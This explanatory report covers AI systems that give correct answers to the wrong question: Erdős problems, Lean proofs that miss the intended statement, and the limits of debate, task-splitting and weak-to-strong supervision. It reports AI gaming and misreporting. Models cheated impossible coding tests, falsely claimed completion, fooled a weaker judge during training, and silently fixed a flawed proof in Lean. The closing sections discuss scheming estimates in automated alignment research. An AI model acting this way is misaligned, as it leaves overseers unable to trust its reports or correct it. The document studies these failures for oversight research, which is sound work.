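Software maintainers judge a patch by more than whether it passes their tests. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, compared the two standards in its *Research Update* (2025), using 18 tasks from two open-source projects. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's solutions passed the maintainers' tests 38% of the time. METR's staff reviewed 15 of the solutions and found none ready to merge into the projects' code.

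Most of the faults were inadequate tests, poor documentation or untidy code, which are not evidence that the model solved a different problem. One of the four reviewed solutions that had passed the tests lacked some core function or got it wrong. METR estimated that the passing solutions would take an average of 26 minutes to fix, about a third of the time the original developers had needed for the whole task.

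In a larger study by METR (2026), four maintainers from three projects in SWE-bench Verified reviewed 296 AI-written patches without knowing who or what had written them. They also reviewed 47 human patches that the projects had already accepted, and approved only 68%, which shows how much such decisions vary. After adjusting for this, METR found that maintainers would reject about half of the AI patches that passed the tests.

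The reasons ranged from poor style to breaking other code or failing to fix the issue. The mix of reasons varied by model. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the tests more often than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but maintainers also found more of its passing patches faulty in their core function. Claude Sonnet 4.5 improved on Claude Opus 4 mainly in code quality.

METR warns against reading the result as a limit on what AI can do. The models had one attempt and no feedback, whereas human developers usually revise their work after review. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from September 2025. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), a later METR report, describes fast progress since then, so the rejection rate for current models may be much lower. But the reason for the gap remains, which is that a test checks only the behaviour its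 author thought of.

### Sound reasoning from a misread question

Whether a step-by-step check catches a substituted problem depends on where the substitution happens. In the earlier example of a proof that covers only even numbers, the first step might write n as 2k. If the model's stated theorem covers all whole numbers, a careful verifier can flag this step because nothing in the premises makes n even.

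If the model has instead stated a theorem about even numbers, every step is valid, so the step scores and their product are all close to 1. Each module of a pseudo-formal version follows from its premises, and an agent using Sun's method can expand every line. Because the proof is sound, checking the steps more thoroughly only adds evidence of its soundness.

When Barkallah and colleagues tested First Proof solutions, they added a separate check that the proof addresses the right problem. Before looking for errors in the argument, a model compares the theorem the proof sets out to establish with the original problem. This should catch a proof that covers only even numbers when the problem is about every number, but it depends on the model reading the problem correctly. It also can't catch a proof that matches the problem's wording but not what the problem's author meant.

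## Correct solutions to the wrong question

The largest count of valid proofs that miss the intended question comes from Google DeepMind's work on Paul Erdős's problems, which the mathematician Thomas Bloom collects on a website. In December 2025, Feng and colleagues ran Aletheia on all 700 problems the site then listed as open. People graded the answers that passed Aletheia's verifier.

| Stage | Number |
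|---|---|
| Problems attempted | 700 |
| Answers that passed the verifier | 212 |
| Answers that people could mark as right or wrong | 200 |
| Technically correct answers | 63 |
| Correct answers to the intended question | 13 |

Of the 200 graded answers, 137 were fundamentally flawed, 50 were valid solutions to something Erdős had not meant, often something trivial, and 13 solved the intended problem. When the verifier approved an answer, the argument was therefore sound about 32% of the time, but it solved the intended problem only 6.5% of the time. The 13 successes were also modest, since eight of those problems already had solutions in the literature.

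Aletheia may have misread only a minority of the problems, even though 50 of its 63 sound answers were off target. Suppose it misread one in five, or 140, and solved 36% of those because the misread versions were much easier, compared with 2.3% of the 560 it read correctly. It would then have given 50 sound answers to the wrong question and 13 to the right one, which matches the actual counts. When the real problems are very hard, occasional misreadings can produce most of the sound answers.

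The team also reports that Aletheia tends to interpret a question in whichever way makes it easiest to answer. The counts can't confirm this, because a model that picked interpretations at random would also solve mainly the easy versions.

In most of the off-target cases, Aletheia confused two legitimate meanings of a technical term because it had not been given the conventions that Bloom's site uses. One such term was convolution, a way of combining two sequences into a third. To get the sixth term, additive convolution uses pairs of positions that add up to 6, while Dirichlet convolution uses pairs that multiply to 6. Supplying the site's definitions would probably have prevented many of these misreadings.

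Some other problems were too easy because their statements, either on the website or in Erdős's own writings, omitted a condition or contained a copying error. For Problem 75, Aletheia correctly solved a non-trivial problem that the site had copied accurately from a 1995 paper by Erdős. After consulting outside experts, however, Feng and colleagues concluded that Erdős's own formulation was flawed.

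The slowest part of the work was finding out whether each solution was already in the literature and whether it addressed the intended problem. Checking the mathematics took less time.

### What a Lean proof guarantees

Computers can now check many proofs, but this doesn't remove the difficulty. Lean is the most widely used tool for AI-written proofs. Its chief architect, de Moura (2026), describes it in *Lean* as both a programming language and a proof assistant. A mathematician or an AI system writes a statement and its proof as code, and a small program called the kernel checks every step. Users need to trust only the kernel, and they can export a proof and check it with other software.

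If Lean's kernel accepts a proof with no extra assumptions and no placeholders for missing steps, the formal statement follows from the standard axioms, unless the kernel's acceptance was due to a bug in Lean. Lean has had at least one serious bug. Even without bugs, the kernel doesn't check whether the formal statement matches the intended one.

Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog about Lean for mathematicians, illustrates this with Fermat's Last Theorem. Its example is a Lean statement that for all natural numbers a, b, c and n with n ≥ 3,

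aⁿ + bⁿ ≠ cⁿ.

This statement is false because Lean counts 0 as a natural number, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. It looks right, though, and Lean accepts it as well-formed.

Anyone who tries to prove this version will fail, which reveals the mistake. But a system that can either prove or disprove a statement could produce a valid disproof, and a reader who saw only the theorem's name would think Fermat was wrong. An error that makes a statement easier but leaves it true is worse, because the proof succeeds and the mistake can go unnoticed.

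Automatic formalization, in which an AI system translates ordinary mathematics into Lean, involves translating both statements and proofs. *Lecture 6 — Auto-formalization of mathematics with Lean* explains that the difficulty in translating a statement is keeping its meaning, which Lean's kernel can't check. The kernel can check a translated proof, but only as a proof of the formal statement, which may differ in meaning from the original.

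### Erdős 124 and the missing condition

In November 2025, Aristotle, an AI system from the company Harmonic, proved Erdős Problem 124 in Lean. The problem takes a set of different whole numbers, called bases, that are all at least 3 and for which the sum of 1/(d − 1) over all the bases d is at least 1. For example, 3, 4 and 7 qualify, because 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/6 = 1. The question is whether every sufficiently large whole number is a sum of powers of these bases, using each power of each base at most once.

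Google DeepMind's *Erdős Problem 124* gives two versions of the problem in Lean. The easier one allows the power d⁰, which equals 1. The harder one allows only powers from dᵏ upwards, where k is at least 1, and requires that the bases have no common factor.

The 1s make a great difference. Mindplex's *Harmonic's AI Aristotle claims solution to historic math puzzle* quotes the mathematician Terence Tao as saying that Erdős omitted a key hypothesis, and that without it the problem follows from a known result, Brown's criterion. The criterion applies to a list of whole numbers in increasing order, starting with 1. If no number exceeds the sum of the earlier ones by more than 1, then every positive whole number is a sum of numbers from the list, each used at most once.

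To apply this to the easier version, list all the powers of all the bases in order, and let x be any number on the list greater than 1. For a base d, the powers smaller than x are 1, d, d² and so on up to some dᵐ. They add up to

(dᵐ⁺¹ − 1)/(d − 1) ≥ (x − 1)/(d − 1),

because the next power, dᵐ⁺¹, is at least x. Adding these totals for all the bases gives at least x − 1, since the sum of 1/(d − 1) is at least 1. So x exceeds the total of the earlier numbers by at most 1, and the criterion applies.

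In the harder version, removing the 1s lowers the total for each base by 1. With three bases, the earlier numbers may then add up to only x − 4, and the argument fails.

In a discussion archived in Zulip Chat Archive's *Erdos 124 AI Solution* (2025), Bloom wrote that Aristotle's proof was correct and that Erdős had asked the easier question in two problem collections published in 1997. The harder question came from the original paper, which Erdős wrote with three colleagues, and Aristotle's proof appeared to contribute nothing to solving it. Bloom speculated that Erdős may have miswritten the problem in the later collections.

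Aristotle therefore didn't substitute a simpler problem for the one it received. Erdős had probably made the substitution long before, when he restated the problem for the later collections. Boris Alexeev, who ran the system, believed that the Lean statement faithfully expressed a slightly stronger form of the problem on the website, and nobody in the discussion showed otherwise. Statement fidelity can fail at any stage between the author's idea and the Lean code, including before any AI system is involved.

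### Erdős 728, proved twice

Problem 728 asks how large a + b − n can be if a! b! divides n! (a + b − n)!, where n! means the product of the whole numbers from 1 to n. As stated, the question has a trivial answer. If a = n, then a + b − n = b, so the two products are identical and b can be arbitrarily large. A sensible version has to exclude such cases, for instance by requiring a and b to be at most (1 − ε)n for some fixed ε > 0.

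*Resolution of Erdős Problem #728* (Sothanaphan, 2026) recounts that on 4 January 2026, Kevin Barreto announced a Lean proof from Aristotle, based on an informal argument by GPT-5.2 Pro. The problem statement on the website was vague, and it wasn't clear that Barreto's version was the one Erdős meant. Participants in the site's forum agreed to treat the proof as a partial result and identified the version they thought should count.

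The next day, Barreto asked GPT-5.2 Pro whether its argument would extend to that version. It answered yes, and Aristotle produced a formal proof on 6 January. The final theorem is that for any positive constants C₁ < C₂, there are infinitely many examples with a + b − n between C₁ log n and C₂ log n, even with a and b restricted as above. Sothanaphan describes this as the first Erdős problem that people regard as fully resolved by an AI system on its own.

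Lean had accepted both proofs. The forum's readers, not software, identified the first as partial. Once they had settled which question was intended, the AI systems answered it in about a day.

### OpenAI's 372 problems

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released 722 papers on 372 open problems, all by an unreleased model. According to OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, the average result took the equivalent of roughly three hours of ChatGPT Pro's thinking. At that rate, an AI company can produce results much faster than mathematicians can read them.

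*On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that OpenAI presented 63% of the problems as fully solved and another 27% as solved in special cases. A complete Lean proof accompanied 42%. Four days after the release, three papers had been withdrawn and 14 others had needed repairs, which Leech and colleagues consider normal for advanced mathematics.

According to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026), a sign error had invalidated an argument in one paper and a construction that the two others relied on. The withdrawals had nothing to do with misread questions. None of the three papers had a Lean proof, and Lean would catch a sign error.

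Leech and colleagues wrote that, as of 10 October, nobody had confirmed that the Lean statements matched the original problems. By 12 November, Xena could report that for around 38 of the 290 theorems with Lean code (13%), the code did not state the paper's main theorem. This figure includes only the most obvious kind of mismatch, since code that seems to state the main theorem may still have dropped a condition.

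One of the 38 papers claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, a question in algebra open since 1960. The main theorem in its Lean code is only Corollary 5.4 of the paper. The Xena post suggests that OpenAI published before some of the formalizations were complete. It adds that nobody had yet tested the rest of the code systematically, but gives no reason to expect failures.

### Declared and undeclared special cases

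A proof of a special case can be valuable, especially for a problem nobody has solved. It becomes a partial-competence error only when someone presents it as a proof of the whole problem. The special-case solutions to 27% of OpenAI's problems are labeled as such, so readers know what remains open.

A Lean project on Reservoir, an index of Lean packages, shows how little effort it takes to declare that a theorem is weaker than the one asked for. The project is about another question of Erdős's, how many pairs among n points in the plane can be exactly one unit apart. Its documentation states that its theorem is weaker than the version in a public benchmark and gives the stronger bound that the benchmark requires.

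The 38 OpenAI theorems are less clear-cut. OpenAI never claimed that the code proved the main results, so it made no false statement. But someone who hears only that the paper on Lech's conjecture "comes with Lean code" will naturally assume that a computer has checked the conjecture.

If a grader gives no credit when a model says it solved only a special case, but mistakenly accepts the same solution when the model doesn't say so, training will teach the model to leave that statement out. Giving partial credit for solutions that state this limit would weaken the incentive.

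### When Lean proves a different argument

A Lean proof can also match the theorem but not the written proof. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes Lost in Translation*, demonstrate this with the claim that

x³ − x² − x + 1 ≥ 0 whenever x ≥ −1.

ChatGPT was given a false proof that factorised the left side as (x − 1)(x + 1)² instead of (x − 1)²(x + 1). At x = 0 the incorrect factorisation gives −1, but the left side equals 1. When asked for the same argument in Lean, ChatGPT corrected the factorisation without saying so and returned a valid proof, so a user could easily have concluded that the original argument was sound.

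Bastounis and colleagues found similar differences in OpenAI's proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. OpenAI announced in September 2026 that solutions of these equations can "blow up", meaning that the speed of the flow becomes infinite. One lemma in the written proof bounds a function's derivatives up to order m using another function's derivatives up to order m + 4. The closest Lean theorem needs derivatives up to order m + 5, so it proves less than the written lemma because it requires a stronger assumption.

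They don't dispute the main theorem, which the Lean code does establish, and they don't claim that the written proof is wrong. The mismatch does no harm if the only question is whether the theorem is true, but it matters to anyone who wants to reuse the lemma, because the computer has checked only the weaker version.

Bastounis and colleagues also prove that no computer program could resolve every ambiguity in mathematical prose, a task they show to be harder than deciding whether an arbitrary program will ever stop. This worst-case result rules out a universal test for statement fidelity, but a program could still translate most ordinary theorems correctly.

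### Checking the statement

A theorem's statement is often much shorter than its proof, so reading it can be a quick way to check that the proof answers the question asked. One of OpenAI's October papers proves a weaker form of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about the zeros of the zeta function, in 199 pages. Leech and colleagues point out that the Lean statement is nine lines long and uses the definition of the zeta function from Mathlib, Lean's main library of mathematics. Experts have checked Mathlib carefully, so the statement is unlikely to have been swapped for an easier one unnoticed.

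Other statements depend on definitions that Mathlib lacks. Xena describes a Lean statement of the Hodge conjecture, another famous open problem, that needs more than 10,000 lines of code beyond Mathlib. The company Axiom has produced a Lean proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem listing all the basic building blocks of finite symmetry. The meaning of the theorem's Lean statement depends on about 5,600 lines of AI-written definitions. The Xena post mentions no one who claims to have carefully checked the definitions of the sporadic groups, the exceptional cases on the list.

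The post calls the existence of the proof by far the strongest evidence that Axiom's statement is right. This is reasonable for one kind of mistake. If a faulty definition left a group off the list, the theorem would be false and no proof could exist. But a definition that covered too many groups would make the theorem easier to prove, so the proof is no evidence against that mistake.

People can write and review the formal statement before any AI system tries to prove it. On Lean's public leaderboard for formalization, reviewers examine each new problem, and software then checks that a submitted proof establishes that exact statement. This stops a model from changing the question, but it can't correct a mistake that the reviewers missed. It also works best where the definitions already exist. Preferred problems on the leaderboard need no more than about a page of extra setup.

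A second model can translate the Lean statement back into ordinary language without seeing the original problem, and a person can then compare the translation with the original. Names in the code may spoil this test. A model that reads "FermatsLastTheorem" may write out the familiar theorem about positive numbers and overlook that the code allows 0, so it is safer to replace informative names with neutral ones first. The person comparing the texts also needs to know the field's conventions, since "convolution" would look right in both even if the word had a different meaning in each.

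**Testing the definitions.** A tester can check a mathematical definition, like a program, on inputs with known answers. Setting a, b and c to 0 exposes the faulty version of Fermat's Last Theorem. For Problem 124, a tester could check which numbers are sums of distinct powers of 3. If the definition allows 3⁰, 4 should qualify, because it equals 1 + 3, and 5 should not. If the powers start at 3¹, 4 should fail as well. Known theorems can serve as larger tests, because a faulty definition might make one of them impossible to prove. Google DeepMind's page on the problem states several earlier results in Lean, including one for the bases 3, 4 and 7.

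These tests show whether the code does what the tester expects. They can't show whether Erdős wanted to allow 3⁰.

Two people, or two AI systems, can formalize a problem separately and then try to prove in Lean that their statements are equivalent. Failure suggests that at least one of them misread the problem. Often one direction is enough, because if the formal statement implies the intended one, a proof of the first also proves the second. A strengthened version of a problem is therefore acceptable.

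This check can mislead because any two statements that have been proved are logically equivalent. For example, a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem and a proof that 1 + 1 = 2 together show that the two statements are equivalent. The comparison is informative only if it doesn't rely on a proof of either statement, so it is best to make it while the problem is still open, or to compare the underlying definitions instead. The check also misses the error if both translators misread the question in the same way, because their statements will agree.

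The person who posed a problem, or an expert who knows its history, can notice when a valid answer doesn't address the intended question. When news of the proof of Problem 124 reached the Lean forum, the mathematician Kevin Buzzard replied that somebody who cared about Erdős's problems first had to confirm the statement. Bloom did so within a few hours. Erdős died in 1996, so Bloom has to work out his intentions from the sources. Quanta Magazine reports that Erdős sometimes stated problems ambiguously, and that Bloom chose the most sensible version of each.

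Even a carefully written question can allow an answer that few people wanted. The Clay Mathematics Institute offers a million dollars for solving the Navier–Stokes problem, and the official problem statement, which the mathematician Charles Fefferman wrote in 2000, explicitly allows an external force on the fluid. OpenAI's proof uses such a force. Howlett writes in *Did OpenAI solve the wrong Navier-Stokes problem?* that most experts had been thinking of the problem without one, and that three mathematicians soon proved that OpenAI's method can't work without a highly contrived force. Luis Silvestre of the University of Chicago considers the Clay problem settled but the main problem still open.

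## What these errors mean for scalable oversight

Researchers have proposed several ways for a weak overseer to supervise a stronger model. The overseer can split a task into parts small enough to judge, have a second model argue against the answer, or train the strong model on a weaker model's labels and hope that it outperforms the weaker model. All three can reduce ordinary errors, but each can still let through an answer to a simpler problem.

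### Splitting a task into parts

When an overseer divides a task, a condition that applies only to the whole task can get lost. Suppose someone splits a proof about all whole numbers into one case for even numbers and another for multiples of three. Reviewers of the two cases will find nothing wrong, because the error is in the split, which leaves out 1, 5, 7 and many other numbers.

*Compositional Self-Improvement* (Shin, Chen and colleagues, 2026) studied this kind of failure in small models. A model solves the parts of a long problem, a fixed rule joins its answers, and the model then trains on the joined answers. In one task, the model adds long numbers in blocks of digits, and the rule writes the block sums side by side. For 1133 + 2244, the block sums are 33 and 77, which correctly give 3377. For 1160 + 2245, they are 33 and 105, so the rule gives 33105 instead of 3405. Both block sums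 are right, but the rule can't carry a digit from one block to the next. With random digits, a carry is needed at about half of the block boundaries.

Let ε be the share of problems in which the model gets at least one part wrong, and ξ the share in which the rule would give a wrong answer even if every part were right. Shin and colleagues show that the share of wrong joined answers, ρ, satisfies

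ξ − ε ≤ ρ ≤ ξ + ε.

If every part is right, ε is zero and ρ equals ξ, so checking the parts more carefully can't remove the errors from joining them. The joined answers are worth using if ξ + ε is below the model's error rate when it attempts the whole problem directly.

In the addition task, the model improved at first and then got worse as it trained on the incorrect sums. When the researchers discarded every problem with a carry between blocks, the model kept improving on numbers of up to 23 digits and even learned to solve problems with such carries. But they could build this filter only because they knew how the rule failed.

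Filtering was not enough in a second task, finding the length of the longest run of a repeated symbol in a string. Joining 01111 and 11200 creates a run of six 1s, but the rule takes the longer of the two separate runs and gives four. Discarding these cases removes the wrong answers, but it also removes every example in which joining the parts creates a longer run. The model's overall accuracy was high, but its accuracy was close to zero on runs three symbols longer than the longest run in either part, with or without the filter.

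Splitting tasks can still help a great deal. On questions that require several linked facts and on short programs made of several commands, training a model on answers joined from subtasks worked much better than training it on its own direct answers. Coverage mattered there too. The trained model wrote 88% of the programs correctly when all their commands had appeared in the joined examples, but only 46% when none had, even though it had learned every command separately.

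High scores on parts of a task can also hide a failure to complete it. Deveci, Tan Çalık and colleagues (2026) tested models on *ArgGYM*, a benchmark of reasoning with exceptions and counterarguments, and found that the models often recovered much of a structured answer without completing the task.

### Debate between models

In a debate, one model defends an answer, another can attack it, and a weaker judge decides. Debate can help catch omissions because a dropped condition is hard to find but easy to confirm. Once a critic points out that a proof covers only even numbers, the judge just has to reread the question. This works only if the critic notices the omission and the judge checks the objection.

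In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) tested both requirements with five pairs of models on programming problems and on ARC-AGI-2, a harder set of grid puzzles than the one LeGris and colleagues used. One model proposed an answer, a copy of the same model acted as a critic who could agree or disagree, and a weaker model judged whether the answer was correct. For comparison, the proposer also defended its answer without a critic. The researchers scored the judges on a measure that weights correct and incorrect answers equally, and read samples of the judges' reasoning to see how often they had worked through the problem themselves.

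| Debater and judge | Task | Change in judge's score with a critic | Judge checked for itself, without → with a critic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | +15.7 points | 100% → 100% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | +14.0 points | 88% → 91% |
| Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | Programs | +14.0 points | 99% → 98% |
| GPT-OSS-120B, GPT-OSS-20B | Programs | +1.4 points | 82% → 31% |
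| Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | Programs | −0.2 points | 67% → 53% |

The gain for the larger Qwen pair fell to 7.3 points with a simpler prompt. In the three pairs that benefited, the critic was better than the unaided judge at recognising wrong answers, and false acceptances fell by 7.3 to 10.0 points. In the other two, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge tended to summarise the critic's opinion instead of testing it. It is plausible that a critic helps when it recognises wrong answers better than the judge does, but five pairs are too few to establish a rule.

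These results are less encouraging for substituted problems than for errors in general. In the successful pairs, judges with a critic scored within 3 points of the critic, so they had largely followed its judgement. If the critic misses a dropped condition, the judge probably will too. The critics' mistakes were mostly approvals of wrong answers. Elasky and colleagues report that errors on the puzzles came mostly from accepting the proposer's way of seeing the problem. Further rounds of argument made no measurable difference.

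Debate can also supply the reward during training. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Google DeepMind researchers trained a Gemini 2.5 Flash-class model on mathematics questions, with the weaker Flash Lite as the judge. Without a critic, the model learned to fool the judge, and its accuracy peaked early at 72.6% and then fell. With a critic, the judge stayed reliable for much longer, and the model's accuracy peaked at 74.7%. Training on the true answers reached 77.3%, so debate closed about 45% of the gap between training without a critic and training on the true answers.

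The critic could fool the judge as well. In early runs without a word limit, its critiques grew longer and it won almost every debate, even against correct solutions. Limits of up to 150 words prevented this, but a critic may need more to explain why a long proof doesn't prove the required statement. The experiment also doesn't show whether debate exposes a faulty argument for a correct answer, because the judge assessed only the final answer.

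The benefit also varies with the judge. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) reports that debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy as a judge from 84.85% to 90.40%. Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from 85.26% to 78.95%, although a drop of that size could be due to chance (p = 0.068).

### Learning from a weaker model's labels

A strong model trained on a weaker model's labels can become more accurate than the weaker model, which researchers call weak-to-strong generalization. One reason is that random errors tend to average out. Suppose each label has a 30% chance of being wrong, and the strong model in effect takes the majority of 25 labels on similar examples. If the errors are independent, the majority is wrong only about 2% of the time. But if all 25 labels come from the same faulty rule, averaging them doesn't reduce the error.

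Suppose two teachers label leap years for their students. The first knows the full rule but mislabels three random years in every 400. The second uses "divisible by 4", which is wrong equally often. A student will probably ignore the first teacher's errors but learn the second teacher's rule, as with the grading mistakes that Harris and colleagues discuss.

Li and Cai (2026), in *Accuracy Is Not Value*, analysed this mathematically. They divide the teacher's error into a part that the student can represent, which it learns, and a part that it can't, which it filters out. For one standard type of student, the average squared error is

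student's error = A + inherited part of the teacher's error,

where A is the error that would remain even with perfect labels. In one of their examples, the teachers have an average squared error of 5 in two different situations, but the student's error is 3 in one and 6 in the other. Measuring the teachers' accuracy therefore doesn't reveal how much a student will learn from them. A more capable student can represent more patterns, which lowers A but may also let it copy more of the teacher's mistakes.

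Comparing several teachers doesn't reveal an error that they all share. If every teacher's answer is too high by the same amount, the differences between their answers don't change. Li and Cai construct two situations in which the correct answers differ but each teacher's labels are the same in both. A student that learns from the first teacher does better than that teacher in one situation and worse in the other. No amount of unlabelled data can show which situation is real.

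Some correct labels can resolve what the teachers leave unresolved, and the number needed depends on how much that is, not on the size of the student. But when an AI has answered a simpler problem, the person who supplies those labels also has to notice the condition it dropped. The theory covers students whose predictions depend linearly on the labels, so it may not apply to training a whole language model.

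Another approach is to learn which labels to trust. *Trust Functions* (2026) warns that confidently wrong labels can destabilise a student's training when the data fall outside the teacher's knowledge. Confidence is a poor way to tell whether a model has answered a simpler problem than the one asked, because a model that consistently applies a wrong rule may be very confident.

### Why AI safety research may hide its errors

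The consequences could be most serious if AI systems do the research used to decide whether other AI systems are safe. *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*, by Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the UK government's AI Security Institute (May 2026), considers a plan to automate alignment research, which aims to make AI systems behave as people intend. In this plan, each generation of AI agents helps to study the next and to estimate the probability that it is scheming, meaning that it pursues a hidden objective. If the estimate is low enough, developers deploy the new agent, which then helps to assess its own successor.

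Bowkis and colleagues argue that the estimate could be badly wrong even if the agents doing the research are not scheming. Much of the work consists of what they call hard-to-supervise fuzzy tasks, which have no clear criteria for success and on which human judgement is systematically flawed. For example, researchers can't safely test whether a powerful system would do serious harm by giving it the chance. They have to measure something else, such as its performance on honesty tests, and judge how much that shows.

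This gives an agent many chances to answer a simpler problem than the one asked. For example, "Does the model pass this honesty test?" is much easier to answer than "Is the model honest?", and an agent could study the first question flawlessly and present the result as an answer to the second.

People make such mistakes too, but Bowkis and colleagues give four reasons why AI-generated research could contain more errors that reviewers miss:

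- **Training for approval.** Developers train agents on human feedback, which favours work that looks correct to reviewers. As in the earlier arithmetic on imperfect graders, the remaining errors are mostly those that reviewers fail to notice.
- **Unfamiliar mistakes.** An agent might name a file "scheming_test.py" and so tell the model under test what the test is for. A human researcher would be unlikely to do this, so a reviewer might not look for it.
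- **Arguments people can't follow.** A method for aligning a system much more capable than people may rely on concepts that its reviewers don't understand.
- **Shared origins.** Agents with the same weights, training data and training process are likely to make the same mistakes.

The paper's introduction adds a fifth reason, which is that agents can produce far more research than people. This means more errors in total and more pressure on reviewers to hurry.

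The paper makes an argument and doesn't report an experiment, but it cites some worrying behaviour in current models. When Anthropic gave Claude Opus 4.7 impossible coding tasks, the model tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time. In OpenAI's tests, GPT-5.5 falsely reported completing such a task in 29% of samples. Bowkis and colleagues acknowledge that many errors of this kind are still fairly easy to catch.

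### Adding up evidence that shares a flaw

Even if every study is sound, people can draw the wrong conclusion by treating related studies as independent. For example, suppose ten reviewers each miss 30% of errors. If they miss errors independently, the probability that all ten miss a given error is 0.3^10, or about 6 in a million. If a shared blind spot makes them all miss the same errors, that probability is 30%.

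A much smaller shared blind spot does nearly as much damage. Suppose 5% of errors are invisible to every reviewer, and each reviewer independently misses about 26% of the rest, so each still misses 30% overall. The correlation between any two reviewers is then only 0.12, which could look harmless. But the chance that all ten miss an error is 5%, more than 8,000 times what it would be if their misses were fully independent. After the first few reviewers, almost every remaining error is one that none of them can see, so adding more of the same reviewers would catch almost no more errors.

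Several papers can each be correct given their assumptions and still lead to a wrong combined estimate. Bowkis and colleagues give the example of ten papers that each provide evidence that a new agent isn't scheming. Suppose the probability of scheming was 20% beforehand and each paper halves the odds. If the papers are independent, the probability falls to about 0.02%. But suppose all ten depend on one theory of how AI agents behave, and there is still a 10% chance that the theory is wrong and the papers show nothing. The probability is then at least 10% of 20%, or 2%, which is about 80 times higher.

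These connections can be hard to find. Bowkis and colleagues point out that a group of papers can depend on one another even if no two of them are correlated. The connections can also change suddenly. For example, if a new agent learns to manipulate its own training, every paper that assumed it couldn't fails at the same time.

Debate and decomposition don't yet solve this. In the standard form of debate, debaters break a claim into deductive steps, so a judge can test one disputed step. But a safety assessment has to combine many probabilities, and somebody must judge how much they depend on one another. An overseer could ask an agent to pick a few crucial papers, but would then have to trust its choice. Bowkis and colleagues suggest instead that agents condense a body of research into a few new studies, and that developers score these by how well another agent can predict the original findings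 from them. People would then have less to read and fewer connections to work out.

### Reasons to expect oversight to keep up

Jan Leike, an alignment researcher at Anthropic, has long argued that evaluating work is easier than producing it. In his talk *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks* (2023), he gave the example of a bug in a large program. A person may struggle to find the bug, but can confirm it once a model points to the faulty line and an input that triggers it. He made the same claim about alignment research in an interview with 80,000 Hours. In the talk, he argued that researchers would have trouble convincing one another of good ideas in the field if those ideas were no easier to evaluate than to invent.

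Leike's approach builds up oversight in levels. People first train an assistant on tasks they can judge alone, then use it to judge harder tasks, and train a better assistant on those. He acknowledged that it is hard to know when to trust the assistant. His principle applies only partly to omissions, because someone has to find a dropped condition before anyone can confirm the omission.

Leike's *Alignment is not solved* (January 2026) argues more broadly that people don't have to align a superintelligence themselves. They need only build an AI researcher that is as good as they are and trustworthy enough to continue the work. Because it would work at a human level in their own field, they could read and understand what it did. Many parts of alignment research also have measures of progress, such as automated tests that try to provoke bad behaviour. For results that are harder to judge, researchers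 could have models replicate the most interesting ones many times.

Replication, like repeated grading, wouldn't catch the error if every copy of the model misread the question in the same way. Leike admits that his team made little progress on hard fuzzy tasks, despite working on them for much of 2025.

Carlsmith, a philosopher who writes about AI risk, is also cautiously optimistic. His 2025 essay *Can we safely automate alignment research?* distinguishes kinds of research by how people evaluate them. Some work aims to improve a number, such as a benchmark score. "Normal science" requires more judgement, but experiments and mathematical checks eventually expose many mistakes. People evaluate conceptual research, which includes philosophy and some alignment work, almost entirely by thinking and arguing, and their record there is much weaker.

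Carlsmith thinks much alignment research is normal science, so people have a good chance of automating it safely. The automated researchers could then run huge numbers of experiments on oversight methods, which would help people evaluate conceptual alignment research. He adds that other fields also need better ways to evaluate AI's work, so companies have a strong financial incentive to develop them.

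An experiment can contradict a prediction and so reveal an error that every reviewer has missed, but only if it tests the condition that the researchers dropped.

### Where the two sides disagree

Researchers could measure some of what is in dispute, such as whether people can recognise mistakes in work at their own level. Leike expects that they can, whereas Bowkis and colleagues point to long-lived scientific errors such as the aether, a substance that nineteenth-century physicists believed carried light. First Proof gives some support to both views. Its referees rejected several proofs of weaker or irrelevant statements, but often disagreed about what was wrong with the proofs they passed.

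Another question is whether mistakes will be found in time. Carlsmith expects experiments to correct much of the research. Bowkis and colleagues agree that repeated testing has corrected other sciences, but argue that an over-optimistic safety assessment could lead to the release of a dangerous system before anyone finds the mistake. The answer probably depends on how well experiments on weaker systems predict the behaviour of stronger ones.

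They also disagree about how much of the work depends on judgement. Leike writes that decisions based on research taste take up only a small fraction of his team's time. Bowkis and colleagues reply, in effect, that seemingly routine tasks involve many small judgements, such as which behaviours to test for and how to present the results. Even if these judgements take little time, they could determine most of the conclusions.

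The evidence on AI errors doesn't clearly favour either side. LeGris and colleagues found that stronger models simplify less, which supports the optimists. They also found that the stronger models' errors were hard to tell apart from human ones, which counts against the prediction of unfamiliar mistakes, at least on visual puzzles. But if AI errors resemble human ones, human reviewers may be prone to them too. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* found that models' mistakes become more alike as the models improve, which supports the concern about shared origins.

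Carlsmith does agree with Bowkis and colleagues that a safety assessment is partly a conceptual project, because somebody has to combine many kinds of evidence into one estimate of risk. Bowkis and colleagues worry most about this step.

### Testing an oversight method

Researchers can test whether a method catches substituted problems by planting some. In his 2023 talk, Leike described a randomised trial in which an evaluator sees a model's original answer or a version with a deliberate flaw, and works either alone or with AI assistance. Comparing evaluators' performance with and without assistance shows how much it helps. Bowkis and colleagues propose a larger version, in which one team has an agent hide errors in a collection of research papers and another team tries to find them with AI help.

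The main objection, raised by a member of Leike's audience, is that a planted flaw may look unnatural. An evaluator could then detect the tampering without understanding the error. Leike agreed that this could be hard to avoid.

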